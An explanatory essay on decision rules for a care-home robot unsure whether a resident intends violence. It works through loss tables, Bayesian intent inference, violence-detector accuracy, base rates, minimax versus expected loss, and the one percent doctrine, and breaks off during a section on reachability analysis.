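# How a robot should act when it is unsure whether a person intends to injure someone: assuming the worst, assuming the best, or acting on the best estimate

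## What does the robot have to decide, and what do the three policies tell it?

A robot that works among people may see one person start what looks like an attack on another. If the robot does nothing and the attack is real, someone may be severely injured, but if it steps in and the attack is not real, it may hurt a person who meant no harm. The robot cannot observe intent directly, so it has to act on a guess. Three possible policies are to assume the worst of the person, to assume the best, or to act on the best available model of what the person is about to do. Choosing between them is a problem in robotics and in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. It is also a problem in ethics and law, because the robot may use force on someone.

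### The man in the corridor

A robot in a care home sees a man walking fast towards another resident with a metal object in his hand. He may be bringing back the footrest of her wheelchair, or he may be about to hit her with the object. The robot has a few seconds to choose one of four actions. It can wait and keep watching, warn them by calling out loudly enough for both to hear, block the man's path by moving between them without taking hold of anyone, or restrain him by force.

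This kind of violence happens in care homes. The newsroom KFF Health News found cases in American federal inspection reports of residents attacking each other with canes, walkers and wheelchair footrests. Pillemer, Teresi and colleagues (2024), in *Estimated Prevalence of Resident-to-Resident Aggression in Assisted Living*, studied 930 residents of 14 facilities in New York State and estimated that 15.2% were involved in aggression between residents within a month. Most of it was verbal, but 4.4% were involved in physical aggression. The robot can't take its probability from these figures, because they are shares of residents, not of men walking fast with something in their hands. The robot itself is also plausible. A humanoid with patrol functions already built has been on trial in a Japanese nursing home since July 2026, according to its maker's press release on APOC Wire, *Japan's donut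 robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (2026).

The robot's *intent estimate*, p, is the probability it assigns to the man being about to injure someone severely. Here p is 0.3, so the probability that he is harmless is 0.7. The robot can make two kinds of error. A *miss* is a failure to intervene against a real attack, and a *false alarm* is an intervention against a person who intended no harm. Pinning a harmless man's arms is a worse false alarm than calling out to him, so each combination of action and actual intent needs its own *loss*, a number for how bad the outcome is, on a scale where 100 is a severe injury to the victim.

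| Action | Loss if he is attacking | Loss if he is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 0 |
| Warn | 60 | 1 |
| Block the path | 20 | 5 |
| Restrain by force | 10 | 40 |

Restraint has a loss of 10 even against a real attacker, because a struggle can injure him or the other resident, and his injuries count too. Blocking a harmless man has a loss of 5 because it may frighten him, or make him fall if he is unsteady on his feet.

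Nobody measured these numbers, though some of what goes into them is factual. The loss for warning is 60 if a shout stops four attacks in ten and the other six end in severe injury, and an experiment could in principle correct the four in ten. But no experiment could show that holding down a frightened old man who was returning a footrest is 40% as bad as a severe injury to somebody else. Whoever programs the robot makes that moral judgement, openly or not, and other people may reasonably make it differently. Such disagreement can arise without violence. In its instructions for generating scenes, *RobotValues* (2026), a test of household robots, called for ordinary domestic situations in which "reasonable observers could disagree about what the robot should do".

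### Why this is not like predicting an accident

Researchers already test robots on a related problem. *PhysiOmniDuplex-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for robots that deal with people in real surroundings, includes a scene with a fall risk. The robot should recognise the risk and alert the caregiver promptly, without being asked. When the evidence is too weak to justify approaching a person unasked, it should stay available and not interrupt. A fall has a probability, as an attack does, and one could write a loss table for it, but the corridor case is still harder.

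A robot can see a wet floor or an unsteady walk through its camera, but it has to infer intent. According to the trade site Police1, some American police instructors teach officers to look for ability (the person has the means to injure someone seriously), opportunity (they are close enough to use those means) and intent (they are using or threatening to use them in a way that puts someone in jeopardy). The robot can judge ability and opportunity more or less from the picture, since it sees a metal object and a shrinking distance.

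A person can have both the ability and the opportunity to injure someone without any hostile intent. The philosopher Jennifer Page retells an example in *Defensive Killing by Police* (2023). One night, a US customs officer, Nick Jacobellis, asked a man in a stopped car whether there were any firearms in it. The man did not answer. He leaned forward very quickly and opened the glove compartment, and Jacobellis raised his pistol and prepared to shoot. There was a gun in the glove compartment and the man was reaching for it, so perfect object recognition would have made him look more dangerous. He froze in time, and the officers then cleared him and the woman with him of any wrongdoing.

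People can also disguise what they intend. Cooney, Shiomi and colleagues (2023) warn in *A Broad View on Robot Self-Defense* that an attacker may pretend to have stopped, or to be complying, and then carry on. They call detecting such deception "Byzantine" intention recognition. They also ask whether people might fake an attack in front of a robot to get it to do something, in which case the danger would come from the robot. A robot can also be fooled when nobody is trying to deceive it, because jokes, skits and play-fighting can look like attacks.

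The robot also can't wait until it is sure. Page discusses police officers who see a hand move as if to draw a gun. By the time the gun is visible, an attacker is already in a position to fire. In the corridor, the robot would be sure only once the metal object was coming down. There is often some evidence before that. Eilon Caspi, who studies altercations between care-home residents, says in NPR's *Violence repeatedly erupts in dementia care despite warnings, inspections show* (2026) that the vast majority have warning signs. But some of those signs come months ahead and others only seconds ahead.

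All of this makes intent harder to estimate than a fall. The moral problem also differs, because a mistake can harm someone other than the person the robot is trying to help. A robot that wrongly reaches out to steady someone has at least tried to help the person it touches. In the corridor, the robot would hurt the man to protect someone else, and whether it may do so depends partly on what he intends. Philosophers of self-defence call a person *liable* to defensive harm if that harm does not wrong them and they have no justified complaint against it. An aggressor reaching for a gun is the standard example. Someone who lowers a tired arm after the police have told him to raise it is not liable, however alarming the movement. Page uses the term "uncertain threat scenarios" for cases in which the defender's evidence does not settle whether the person is liable. So p bears both on whether an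 injury will happen and on whether the man has a claim not to be hurt.

Even that is too simple in a care home. Dementia can impair the brain circuits for impulse control and threat perception, as NPR reports, so the man might intend to hit the other resident while believing that he is the one in danger. Page notes that philosophers disagree about what makes a person liable to harm, and culpability is only one proposed criterion. If liability requires culpability, this man could be a real attacker and still not be liable. The loss table has no separate column for him because it covers what he is about to do, not how far he is to blame for it.

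### What each policy picks

Three policies turn into five rules once someone has to program them.

| Policy | What the robot compares | Choice at p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming the worst | Losses if he is attacking | Restrain |
| Assuming the best | Losses if he is harmless | Wait |
| Minimax | Each action's larger loss | Block |
| Most-likely | Losses under the more probable hypothesis | Wait |
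| Expected-loss | Average losses, weighted by probability | Block |

*Assuming the worst* means acting as if the man certainly intends to attack, so the robot looks only at the attack column, where restraint has the lowest loss. *Assuming the best* means acting as if he certainly intends no harm, so the robot looks only at the harmless column, where no action has a lower loss than waiting. Neither policy uses p, so under either one the robot would do the same thing whether it gave the attack a probability of 0.01 or 0.99.

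Assuming the worst about a person's intent is different from guarding against the worst *outcome*, a rule decision theorists call *minimax*. Lecture notes from Simon Fraser University define it formally as finding the largest loss each action could bring under any "state of nature" (any way the facts might turn out), then taking the action for which that loss is smallest. In the corridor, the largest losses are 100 for waiting, 60 for warning, 20 for blocking and 40 for restraint, so the robot blocks.

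The 40 matters because restraint has its worst outcome when the robot holds down a harmless man, not when the man attacks. A robot that assumes he intends harm ignores that outcome. Someone who asks for a cautious robot could want it to assume the worst about the man, in which case it seizes him, or to choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad, in which case it stands in his way.

"Act on the best available model" hides a similar ambiguity. The robot might take its likeliest hypothesis and act as if it were true, which is the *most-likely policy*. With p at 0.3 the man is probably harmless, so the robot waits, exactly as it would if it assumed the best of everyone. Or the robot might keep its whole probability distribution and choose the action with the lowest loss on average, which is the *expected-loss policy*. This is the textbook approach: University of Bath's *Statistical Decision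 Theory*, a set of lecture notes, defines the risk of a decision as its loss averaged over the whole distribution, and the rule is to minimise that. With two hypotheses the average is p times the loss if he is attacking, plus (1 − p) times the loss if he is harmless:

- Wait: 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0 = 30
- Warn: 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 1 = 18.7
- Block the path: 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 5 = 9.5
- Restrain by force: 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 40 = 31

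Waiting has more than three times the expected loss of blocking, but under the most-likely policy the robot would wait, given the same 0.3.

The difference arises because the most-likely policy rounds the probability of harmful intent to 0 or 1. It treats a 30% chance of a severe injury as no chance, and would do the same at 49%, when waiting has an expected loss of 49 and blocking about 12. Just above one half, the robot would restrain the person. It would not warn or block at any value of p, because neither is the best action in either column, and both are useful only when the robot is unsure. In a similar example from the Simon Fraser University notes, a traveller who is pretty sure of sun rides a bicycle, one who thinks rain very likely takes the car, and one who thinks it a toss-up takes the bus. Travellers who settled on a forecast and then acted as if it were certain would never take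 the bus.

An odder problem with acting on the likeliest hypothesis is that the choice can depend on how the robot divides up the possibilities. Suppose it splits "harmless" into three explanations: he is returning the footrest (0.28), he is taking it to be repaired (0.22), or he is hurrying past to the door (0.2). Nothing about the man has changed and p is still 0.3, but "attack" is now the likeliest hypothesis, so the robot will restrain him. The expected loss of blocking stays at 9.5 however the robot divides the harmless explanations, as long as the losses are the same under each of them.

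Minimax and the expected-loss policy both choose blocking here, but that is a coincidence. If p fell to 0.05, warning would have the lowest expected loss (3.95, against 5.75 for blocking), but minimax, which doesn't use p, would still choose blocking. The agreement also depends on the moral judgements in the table. If the designers thought wrongful restraint less serious and gave it a loss of 15 instead of 40, minimax would choose restraint, because its worst case would be 15, against 20 for blocking. At the original p, the expected-loss policy would still choose blocking, with an expected loss of 9.5 against 13.5 for restraint.

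### When a robot's force could count as defence

Of the four actions, only restraint plainly involves force. Cooney and colleagues have tried to say when a robot may use force on another person's behalf. Their literature search found no paper that directly addressed self-defence as a secondary function of social robots.

They define robot self-defence as a robot's use of force to protect a person in its care from an attacker, when the physical danger is immediate and safe retreat is not possible. Despite the name, a robot that defends only itself does not count, because it can be repaired or replaced. They mainly have in mind robots that do work other than security, such as care, cleaning or transport, and that might defend someone once or twice in their operating lifetime. The robot in the corridor is one of these.

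They suggest that such defence could be permissible if the robot detects an ongoing or imminent threat that it cannot handle without force, if intervening is likely to do less harm than not intervening, and if the robot is confident enough that it can grasp what is happening, assess the risk and deter the attack.

Of these conditions, the comparison of harms gives the man in the corridor little protection. At p = 0.3, restraint has an expected loss of 31 and waiting has 30, so restraint narrowly fails. At p = 0.31 it would narrowly pass, with 30.7 against 31. It would be absurd for the man's treatment to depend on a difference of 0.01 in p, given that blocking does far better than either. A robot that compared force only with doing nothing would use force too readily. The requirement that the threat cannot be handled *without* force does protect him, at least if blocking his path does not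 itself count as force. Cooney and colleagues seem to allow for blocking without force in the story that closes their article, where a car that may not use force still gets between an attacker and a woman, sounds an alarm and floods the area with red light.

Confidence in the robot's abilities matters because the loss table takes them for granted. The loss of 10 for restraining a real attacker assumes that the robot can hold him. If its grip failed half the time, and each failure led to the same severe injury as waiting, the expected loss would rise from 10 to 55. Blocking would then have the lowest loss in the attack column, so even a robot that assumed the worst should block him rather than restrain him.

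The robot can also make mistakes that a single p does not capture. Cooney and colleagues mention mistakes about whether there is a threat, who is the attacker and who is the victim, and how much force to use. The intent estimate covers only whether this man is about to attack. If the other resident has already struck him and he is holding up the footrest to shield himself, a robot that accurately estimates the chance of violence in the corridor could still take hold of the wrong person.

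Cooney and colleagues give no number for how much confidence is enough. In 2023 they thought most robots might lack the abilities involved.

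## How well can a machine estimate that someone intends to injure another person?

The corridor example assumes that p is 0.3. A real robot would have to estimate p from what it sees, within a few seconds, for an event that hardly ever happens. Researchers have studied how people infer goals from movement, how well software recognises violence on video, and how well checklists predict violence by psychiatric patients. The robot needs to know whether this man means to injure someone in the next few seconds, and none of this research measures quite that.

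### From movement to a probability

The standard method is *Bayes' rule*. The robot lists its hypotheses, asks how probable the observed movement would be under each of them, and multiplies that by how probable each hypothesis was beforehand. Suppose that of all the men who walk up to this resident fast with a metal object, one in twenty is about to attack her. The robot then sees that he is holding the object by one end at shoulder height. Suppose 65% of attackers would hold it that way, and 8% of harmless men. (These figures are invented, like those in the loss table.)

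- Attack: 0.05 × 0.65 = 0.0325
- Harmless: 0.95 × 0.08 = 0.076

Dividing 0.0325 by the sum of the two, 0.1085, gives p = 0.30. If he then slows down as he comes within reach, which perhaps 20% of attackers and 80% of harmless men would do, repeating the calculation from p = 0.30 gives about 0.10.

How much a movement changes p depends on its *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the movement if he is attacking divided by its probability if he is harmless. For the raised footrest, this ratio is about 8. A movement that nearly all attackers make is almost no evidence of an attack if nearly all harmless people make it too.

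The difficulty is where the 65% and the 8% come from. Nobody has film of thousands of residents carrying footrests. *Inverse planning* replaces the missing film with a model of how people act. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, start from the idea that people take roughly efficient steps towards what they want. An ordinary planning program takes a goal and works out the actions. Inverse planning takes the actions and asks which goal would make them a sensible plan:

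P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the robot computes the right-hand side for every goal and then scales the results to add up to 1. The planner supplies the first factor on the right. Each step carries a penalty, and the model makes routes to the goal with a lower total penalty more probable, without assuming that people always take the route with the lowest. A parameter, β, sets how efficient people are assumed to be, from wandering a lot at low values to making almost no detours at high values.

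In the first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through simple mazes and rated how likely it was to be heading for each of three marked goals. Some mazes had a wall with a gap in it. When the dot went round the wall even though the gap offered a shorter way to goal B, both the people and the model rated B less likely. The best version of the model, which lets the goal change along the way, correlated with people's ratings at 0.97. A version with one fixed goal correlated at 0.82, because it could only treat a change of direction as noise. Allowing for a change of goal matters in a care home, where a man may set out to return a footrest and lose his temper on the way.

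However, these correlations measure agreement with human observers, not accuracy, so a model that matches people perfectly will also misread the movements they misread.

Robots have also used much simpler rules. In Vanderelst and Winfield's *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), a small humanoid robot had to stop a second robot, which stood in for a human, from pressing the wrong one of two buttons on the floor. It assumed that the second robot's goal was the button most nearly in line with the direction it was walking. The rule worked, but the second robot just walked to whichever button the experimenters had picked. Baker and colleagues tested a similar rule, that the goal is whatever the dot last moved towards. Its predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.96, nearly as well as the full model's. It did badly mainly where the latest steps fitted two goals equally and only the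 earlier path distinguished them.

Direction is often enough to guess a destination, but the man returning the footrest and the man about to swing it are both going to the same wheelchair. The angle rule would identify the destination correctly, but the robot still couldn't tell whether the man intended harm. The rule also returns a single goal without a probability, so a robot relying on it could follow the most-likely policy but not the expected-loss policy. Inverse planning can at least represent the difference between the two men's intentions, provided the list of goals includes goals about other people. Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009) added such goals in *Help or Hinder* to infer whether one agent is helping or hindering another who is trying to get up a hill or open a box.

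### When attacks are rare

The calculation above started from one attack in twenty, which is very high. Suppose instead that attacks occur in 1 of every 10,000 situations the robot meets, and that it has a detector that catches 95% of them and gives a false alarm in 1% of harmless situations. In a million situations:

| | Attacks | Harmless situations | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any alarm | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
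| After one alarm | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| After a second, independent alarm | 90 | 100 | 47% |

After one alarm the man is still almost certainly harmless, because there are about 105 false alarms for every real attack. The detector is strong, with a likelihood ratio of 95, but the base rate is so low that multiplying the odds by 95 still leaves them low. To raise the probability of an attack from 1 in 10,000 to the corridor's 0.3, the robot would need evidence about 4,300 times as probable in an attack as in a harmless situation.

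Two cues of this quality, such as the camera and a microphone that listens for threats, would supply that (95 × 95 is about 9,000) if they were independent. The 47% depends on this, because it assumes that a false alarm from the camera does not make one from the microphone more likely. But two residents wrestling for fun will look and sound like a fight. If half of the camera's false alarms coincide with one from the microphone, instead of 1% of them, two alarms together give p = 1.8%. If a tenth do, p is about 8%.

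Real cues probably overlap a good deal. In *What Do Interaction Representations Actually Measure?*, Ganesh (2026) trained the same small network on several descriptions of the same videos, including boxes drawn around people, crops of the people themselves, and the whole frame. Ganesh measured performance by *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen violent video scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. On a benchmark with 137 violent and 299 normal videos, the boxes reached 0.83, the crops 0.92 and the whole frame 0.96. Oddly, the whole frame did best even though it carries no information about which people are interacting.

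Ganesh then cut each violent video off before the violence began and tested again. Between 39% and 91% of the above-chance separation remained, depending on the benchmark and the description. Some of that may be real early warning, such as one person closing in on another. But in one clip, the only thing before the fight was a title card naming the video's content, and another clip had a website's watermark in every frame. The normal surveillance videos had neither. A detector that seems to predict violence may be responding to signs of where the clip came from, and if two cues both do that, their agreement is only weak evidence that violence is coming.

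The misses also overlapped, since on a smaller benchmark 4 of the 15 violent videos were not reliably detected from any of the descriptions. Detailed body pose did no better there than plain boxes, even though it might be expected to reveal a raised arm. With so few violent videos, however, the test could have missed a small benefit.

### Accuracy on video

A detector's accuracy can collapse in a new place, so a care home would want one that works in its own corridors. Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, built models of normal footage from each of four datasets and used them to flag anything unusual. The models averaged an AUC of 0.70 when tested on the dataset they were built from, and 0.50, which is chance, when tested on a different one. At the setting that caught 90% of the unusual frames, they raised a median of 31,931 false alarms an hour, out of 36,000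 frames.

That figure overstates the problem for a serious system, because Rashidi deliberately chose a simple detector and counted every frame separately. Software that grouped frames into incidents would raise far fewer alarms. The anomalies were also things like bicycles on a footpath and people running, so the test did not measure how well the detector recognises violence. As Rashidi puts it, "Rarity is not threat". For example, a man running down a corridor with a footrest is rare but usually harmless.

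When attacks are rare, the false-alarm rate matters more than anything else about a detector, and it is hard to establish. *VESSI* (2026) describes a test of vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on 50 normal surveillance videos. The test asked about 13 types of crime in three different wordings and counted every "yes" as a false alert. Each model therefore answered 1,950 questions, but about only 50 videos. By a standard rule of thumb, a detector that raised no false alarms on 50 videos could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6% (3 divided by 50). With Ganesh's 299 normal videos, the limit would be about 1%. For p to be about one half after a single alarm, at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the false-alarm rate has to be around 0.01%. Showing that would take about 30,000 harmless situations without one false alarm.

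### Accuracy in predicting violence by patients

Psychiatric studies have larger samples and real outcomes, but they mostly test predictions of later violence rather than estimates of present intent. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) combined 73 samples covering 24,847 people in 13 countries, followed for about four years on average. The tools for predicting violence classed 92% of those who later offended violently as moderate or high risk, but also 64% of those who did not. Of the people classed as moderate or high risk, a median of 41% went on to offend violently.

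That looks far better than the 0.9% in the table above, but the typical base rate of violent offending in these samples was already 32%. Being classed as a risk multiplied the odds by only about 1.4 (0.92 divided by 0.64). For an event with a base rate of 0.010%, the same multiplier would raise p to 0.014%.

Newer work separates short-term from long-term prediction. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence in forensic psychiatric hospitals* (Ramesh, Igoumenou and colleagues, 2018) compared checklists for predicting violence in the next 24 hours with tools meant for longer periods. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of patients who had left secure hospitals. *Violence risk prediction in mental health inpatient settings* (Moscovici, Farrokhi and colleagues, 2024) analysed 88,124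 daily scores from a Toronto hospital where nurses rate every patient on a seven-item checklist.

| Source | What the score predicted | Period | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fazel and colleagues | Violent offending | About 4 years on average | 0.72 |
| Ogonah and colleagues | Violent reoffending after discharge | 3 months to 16 years | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| Ramesh and colleagues, longer-term tools | Violence in hospital | About 2 years on average | 0.68 |
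| Ramesh and colleagues, 24-hour tools | Violence in hospital | 24 hours | 0.83 |
| Moscovici and colleagues, all units | Verbal or physical aggression | 24 hours | 0.73 |
| Moscovici and colleagues, geriatric units | Verbal or physical aggression | 24 hours | 0.66 |

Violence seems to be easier to predict over the next day than over the next few years, probably because the short-term checklists record how someone is behaving now. One of them, the Brøset Violence Checklist, covers confusion, irritability, noise, verbal threats, physical threats and destructive behaviour. A robot could see or hear most of these. *Instruments for Short‐Term (24 h) Violence Risk Assessment* (2025) reports a study in which the checklist identified 83.7% of the violent cases and correctly cleared 89.0% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 7.6. But the 0.83 is based on only ten samples, and the larger Toronto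 study found a lower figure.

The Toronto figures also show the effect of a low base rate in real data. Patients with the top scores of 6 or 7 had about 20 times the hazard of violence of those scoring 0 to 3. Yet an incident followed only 4.7% of those top scores, even counting verbal aggression and property damage. Staff may have prevented some violence, since 59% of patients with high scores received medication for agitation or aggression.

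Results were worst on the geriatric units, the setting most like the corridor. Most patients there had neurocognitive disorders, and Moscovici and colleagues suggest that the checklist's items may be less relevant to them. *Predictive accuracy of the Violence Risk Assessment Checklist for Youth* (2025), a study of 517 young people, also found that accuracy depended on the setting. The checklist predicted violence well on psychiatric wards but not in residential care.

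Even with a perfect 24-hour forecast, the robot would still have most of the work of judging what a resident intends at a given moment, because a resident who will hit somebody today spends nearly all of the day doing other things. A checklist score could reasonably change the probability the robot starts from when it sees him, but it doesn't show what he is doing with the footrest.

### Cases that look like attacks

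In *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots* (2021), Colledanchise imagines people playing airsoft, a game with replica guns, in an abandoned building. A bystander reports trespassers, and the police send in a drone. The drone sees a woman shoot at a man with a rifle and stuns her with a Taser.

The drone in this story saw a gun-shaped object, an aim and a shot, apparently without error. But airsoft players do the same things as attackers, so this evidence doesn't separate the two. Masks on everyone, or a "victim" who shrugs and walks off, would help separate them, but only if "they are playing a game" is among the drone's hypotheses. A drone whose only hypotheses are "attack" and "nothing unusual" will become almost certain of an attack, because a shot is very improbable when nothing unusual is going on.

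Rehearsals are even harder to judge, because actors try to look as if they mean it. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) treats acting as choosing movements that will make an observer infer a particular goal. On that account, a good actor playing a murderer moves in ways that make an inverse planner's estimate of murder as high as possible. If the robot adds "he is acting" to its list of possible explanations, the movements fit that explanation about as well as they fit a real attack, so the robot has to rely on the surroundings and on how common rehearsals are there.

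The same goes for play-fighting, and training data can make it harder to recognise. *FuseMamba-VD* (2025), a paper on recognising violence, merges four datasets of real footage and leaves out others dominated by film scenes and sport. This makes sense because a network trained on film fights as examples of violence learns to count acted fights as real, a mistake the robot needs to avoid. Real footage only partly solves the problem, since the labels record whether a clip shows violence and not what anyone in it intended.

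Disability causes a different kind of error. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) notes that the usual version of inverse planning allows for small, random inefficiencies ("non-systematic deviations") but leaves out other forms of imperfect rationality. Parkinson's disease can make someone take quick, short steps that he has trouble stopping, and he will do it every time he walks. A model that doesn't include this fact can only attribute his speed to his goals, so it may infer that he is hurrying to reach the other resident.

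*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that copes better with poor planning. It can infer a person's goal even when the person fails or has to backtrack. That should help with a resident who takes a wrong turn, but less with one whose body does not carry out what he planned. People also misjudge intent, sometimes fatally. Colledanchise mentions three Swedish police officers who shot dead a disabled man carrying a toy gun, and another officer who fired at a man with autism because he thought the man was holding his own therapist hostage.

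Someone who intends harm can hide it by moving as a harmless person would until the last moment. Basic inverse planning assumes that people act to reach their goals without regard to who is watching, so a patient attacker can keep the likelihood ratio near 1.

### When a score is not a probability

The expected-loss policy multiplies losses by p, so the estimator needs good *calibration*, meaning that attacks follow in about 30% of the cases to which it gives 0.3, about 5% of those to which it gives 0.05, and so on. The AUC does not measure calibration because it depends only on how the videos are ranked. Halving every score would leave the AUC unchanged but would change every expected loss. If attacks follow only 5% of the time when the robot's estimate is 0.3, the robot will block the man's path when, given the losses in the corridor case, it should call out.

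This mistake is easy to make with neural networks because their last step usually squeezes the output into a number between 0 and 1, which looks like a probability. If a network learns from clips of which half are violent, and its scores are perfectly calibrated on such clips, a score of 0.95 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 19. Where attacks occur in 1 of 10,000 situations, the same score means p = 0.19%. In the four test sets that Rashidi used, the share of unusual frames ranged from 6% to 82%, so a score calibrated on one would be badly off on another.

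A designer who knows both base rates can correct for the difference. Inputs unlike anything in the training data are harder to correct for. Colledanchise put up a printed picture of a fire extinguisher and ran it through Google's image-recognition service, which labelled it a fire extinguisher with a score of 94%. That may be a fair score for what the picture showed, but it is useless as the probability that there is a real fire extinguisher on the wall.

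The dependable way to calibrate a score is to record how often violence followed it. In the Toronto hospital, a violent incident followed 0.31% of scores of 0 or 1, 1.46% of scores of 2 or 3, and 3.63% of scores from 4 to 7. Those percentages could be used as probabilities in a loss calculation, at least for that hospital and its definition of violence. Only one of the 50 studies that Ogonah and colleagues reviewed reported calibration.

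A robot would be slow to collect data on attacks. If 1 situation in 10,000 led to an attack, it would take about a million situations to record 100 attacks. Planning methods that allow for a wrong model can reduce the effect of a bad estimate, but they do not supply the missing records. The robot's own actions also make the data less reliable because, like medication on a ward, they can prevent the violence being predicted. If the robot blocks a man's path to a woman and he turns round and leaves, nobody finds out whether he was going to hit her.

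## When should a robot assume the worst?

If the robot can't trust its estimate of p, it could stop using p and prepare for the worst. Statisticians have defended this idea since the 1940s, and engineers build versions of it into working robots. But nearly everyone the robot meets is harmless and has to put up with its caution.

### Reasons to prepare for the worst

Some injuries are permanent, whereas a robot that wrongly blocks a man's path can move aside a few seconds later. That is a good reason to give a severe injury a high loss, as the loss table already does, but not to ignore p. Suppose that 1 encounter in 10,000 is an attack and that blocking stops four attacks in five. Blocking everyone would then do less harm than waiting only if a severe injury were about 12,500 times as bad as blocking a harmless person. In the table it is 20 times as bad. Permanence also counts against force,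 since an old man whom the robot wrestles to the floor may break a hip and never walk again.

A more direct way to give one kind of error priority is to limit its probability and look for the best rule within that limit. The statistician Abraham Wald points out in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) that this may be desirable when one error may lead to loss of life and another only to loss of money. The robot's designers could require it to miss at most 5% of attacks. A detector that catches 95% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1% of harmless situations would meet that requirement, but if only 1 situation in 10,000 is an attack, about 99% of its alarms would be false. In the corridor, both errors can cripple someone, so it isn't obvious which to limit.

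To minimise expected loss, a decision-maker needs to know how probable each state of the world was before any evidence came in. Wald says that in many problems these probabilities don't exist or the experimenter doesn't know them, and that minimax, which needs only the losses, then seems a reasonable solution. A robot in its first week at a care home is close to this position, because it has no record of how often the residents attack each other.

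The rule also makes sense against an opponent. Wald interprets a decision problem as a *zero-sum game* against Nature, in which whatever one player loses the other gains. *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis*, an online essay about the rule, calls Nature "an antagonistic adversary". Nature isn't really antagonistic, but an attacker may be. An attacker who knows that the robot blocks people only when p is high can hide the footrest behind his back and stroll over, but this won't work if the robot blocks him whatever he does.

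### What minimax costs when attacks are rare

The best-known objection to minimax is that it ignores how unlikely the worst case is. The economist John Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, imagines someone in New York choosing between a dull, badly paid job in the city and an excellent job in Chicago that requires catching a plane. The plane could crash and kill them, which is worse than anything that could happen if they took the New York job. Maximin, which is minimax stated for gains instead of losses, therefore requires taking the New York job, however good the Chicago job is and however rare crashes are. By the same reasoning, nobody should ever cross a street. Harsanyi was criticising John Rawls's use of maximin in his theory of justice, but the objection applies equally to robots.

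Suppose the robot has 10,000 encounters, one of which is an attack, and does the same thing every time.

| Action | Loss from the attack | Loss from 9,999 harmless encounters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Warn | 60 | 9,999 | 10,059 |
| Block the path | 20 | 49,995 | 50,015 |
| Restrain by force | 10 | 399,960 | 399,970 |

Always blocking, the minimax choice, has 500 times the total loss of always waiting. Always restraining, as a robot would if it assumed the worst of everyone, has about 4,000 times as much. Nearly all of that loss falls on people who were doing nothing wrong. A robot that ignores p would block a woman carrying a cup of tea as well as the man with the footrest. The totals also leave out any fights the robot starts by frightening people.

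A robot that ignores p can still act as if it believed a particular value of p. Wald shows that, under fairly general conditions, a minimax solution is also the best choice for someone who holds the *least favourable* beliefs, which are the ones that make the best action's expected loss as high as possible. In the corridor, those beliefs put p at 0.78, so the minimax robot acts as if 78% of the people it meets were attackers. Blocking remains the best action down to a p of about 0.09, but even that means one person in eleven is an attacker.

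Harsanyi accepts that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but only where its choice has close to the highest expected utility. The corridor at p = 0.3 is such a case. Where the two rules lead to very different choices, he says, expected utility always gives the reasonable answer. His argument is less convincing as a reply to Wald, who recommended minimax for problems where people don't know the risk, because they know roughly how small the risk of a plane crash is. The robot's situation is in between. It may be unable to tell whether p is 0.01 or 0.05 for this man, but its designers know that far fewer than one encounter in eleven is an attack, and a minimax robot doesn't use that knowledge either.

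### The one percent doctrine

According to the journalist Ron Suskind, the US government adopted a policy of assuming the worst. His book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) describes how Vice President Dick Cheney reacted in November 2001 to intelligence that Pakistani scientists might be helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon. Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance of this, the United States had to treat it as a certainty in its response. Suskind argues that the principle later guided American policy more widely, including towards Iraq.

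The doctrine means assuming the worst once p reaches 0.01. In the corridor, a robot that followed it would look only at the attack column and restrain the man. Restraining him has an expected loss of 39.7, compared with 1 for waiting.

A policy of weighing expected loss is close to the doctrine, and sensible. A nuclear explosion in a city would be so terrible that even a 1% chance of one could justify drastic steps to prevent it. But an expected-loss policy would still multiply the loss by 0.01 and count the harm that the response does in the 99% of cases where there is no plot. The doctrine leaves that harm out. It is also no guide when the response is itself dangerous. If invading a country has a 1% chance of starting a much larger war, the same reasoning would require treating the larger war as a certainty.

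After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American inspectors found no stockpiles of the weapons that had been the main reason for invading. One false alarm doesn't refute the doctrine of acting on 1% chances, since anyone who follows it should expect 99 false alarms for every real threat. But they have to be able to bear the consequences of all those false alarms.

### Robots that treat people as opponents

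Robot engineers use the worst case for a different purpose, which is to stop robots from running into people. The main method is *reachability analysis*, which Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, describe as a zero-sum game. The robot tries to avoid a collision, and the calculation treats the person as trying to cause one. The designer first marks every state in which the two collide. A computer then works backwards in time and adds every earlier state from which the person could force a collision within the next few seconds, whatever the robot did. In simplified form, each state x gets a value:

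V(x) = max over the robot's moves, min over the person's moves, of the smallest gap between them during the next T seconds

If V(x) is zero or less, the person can force a collision from state x. The set of all such states is the *backward reachable tube*. The robot can follow its ordinary plan outside the tube, but when it reaches the edge, a safety controller takes over and steers it away.

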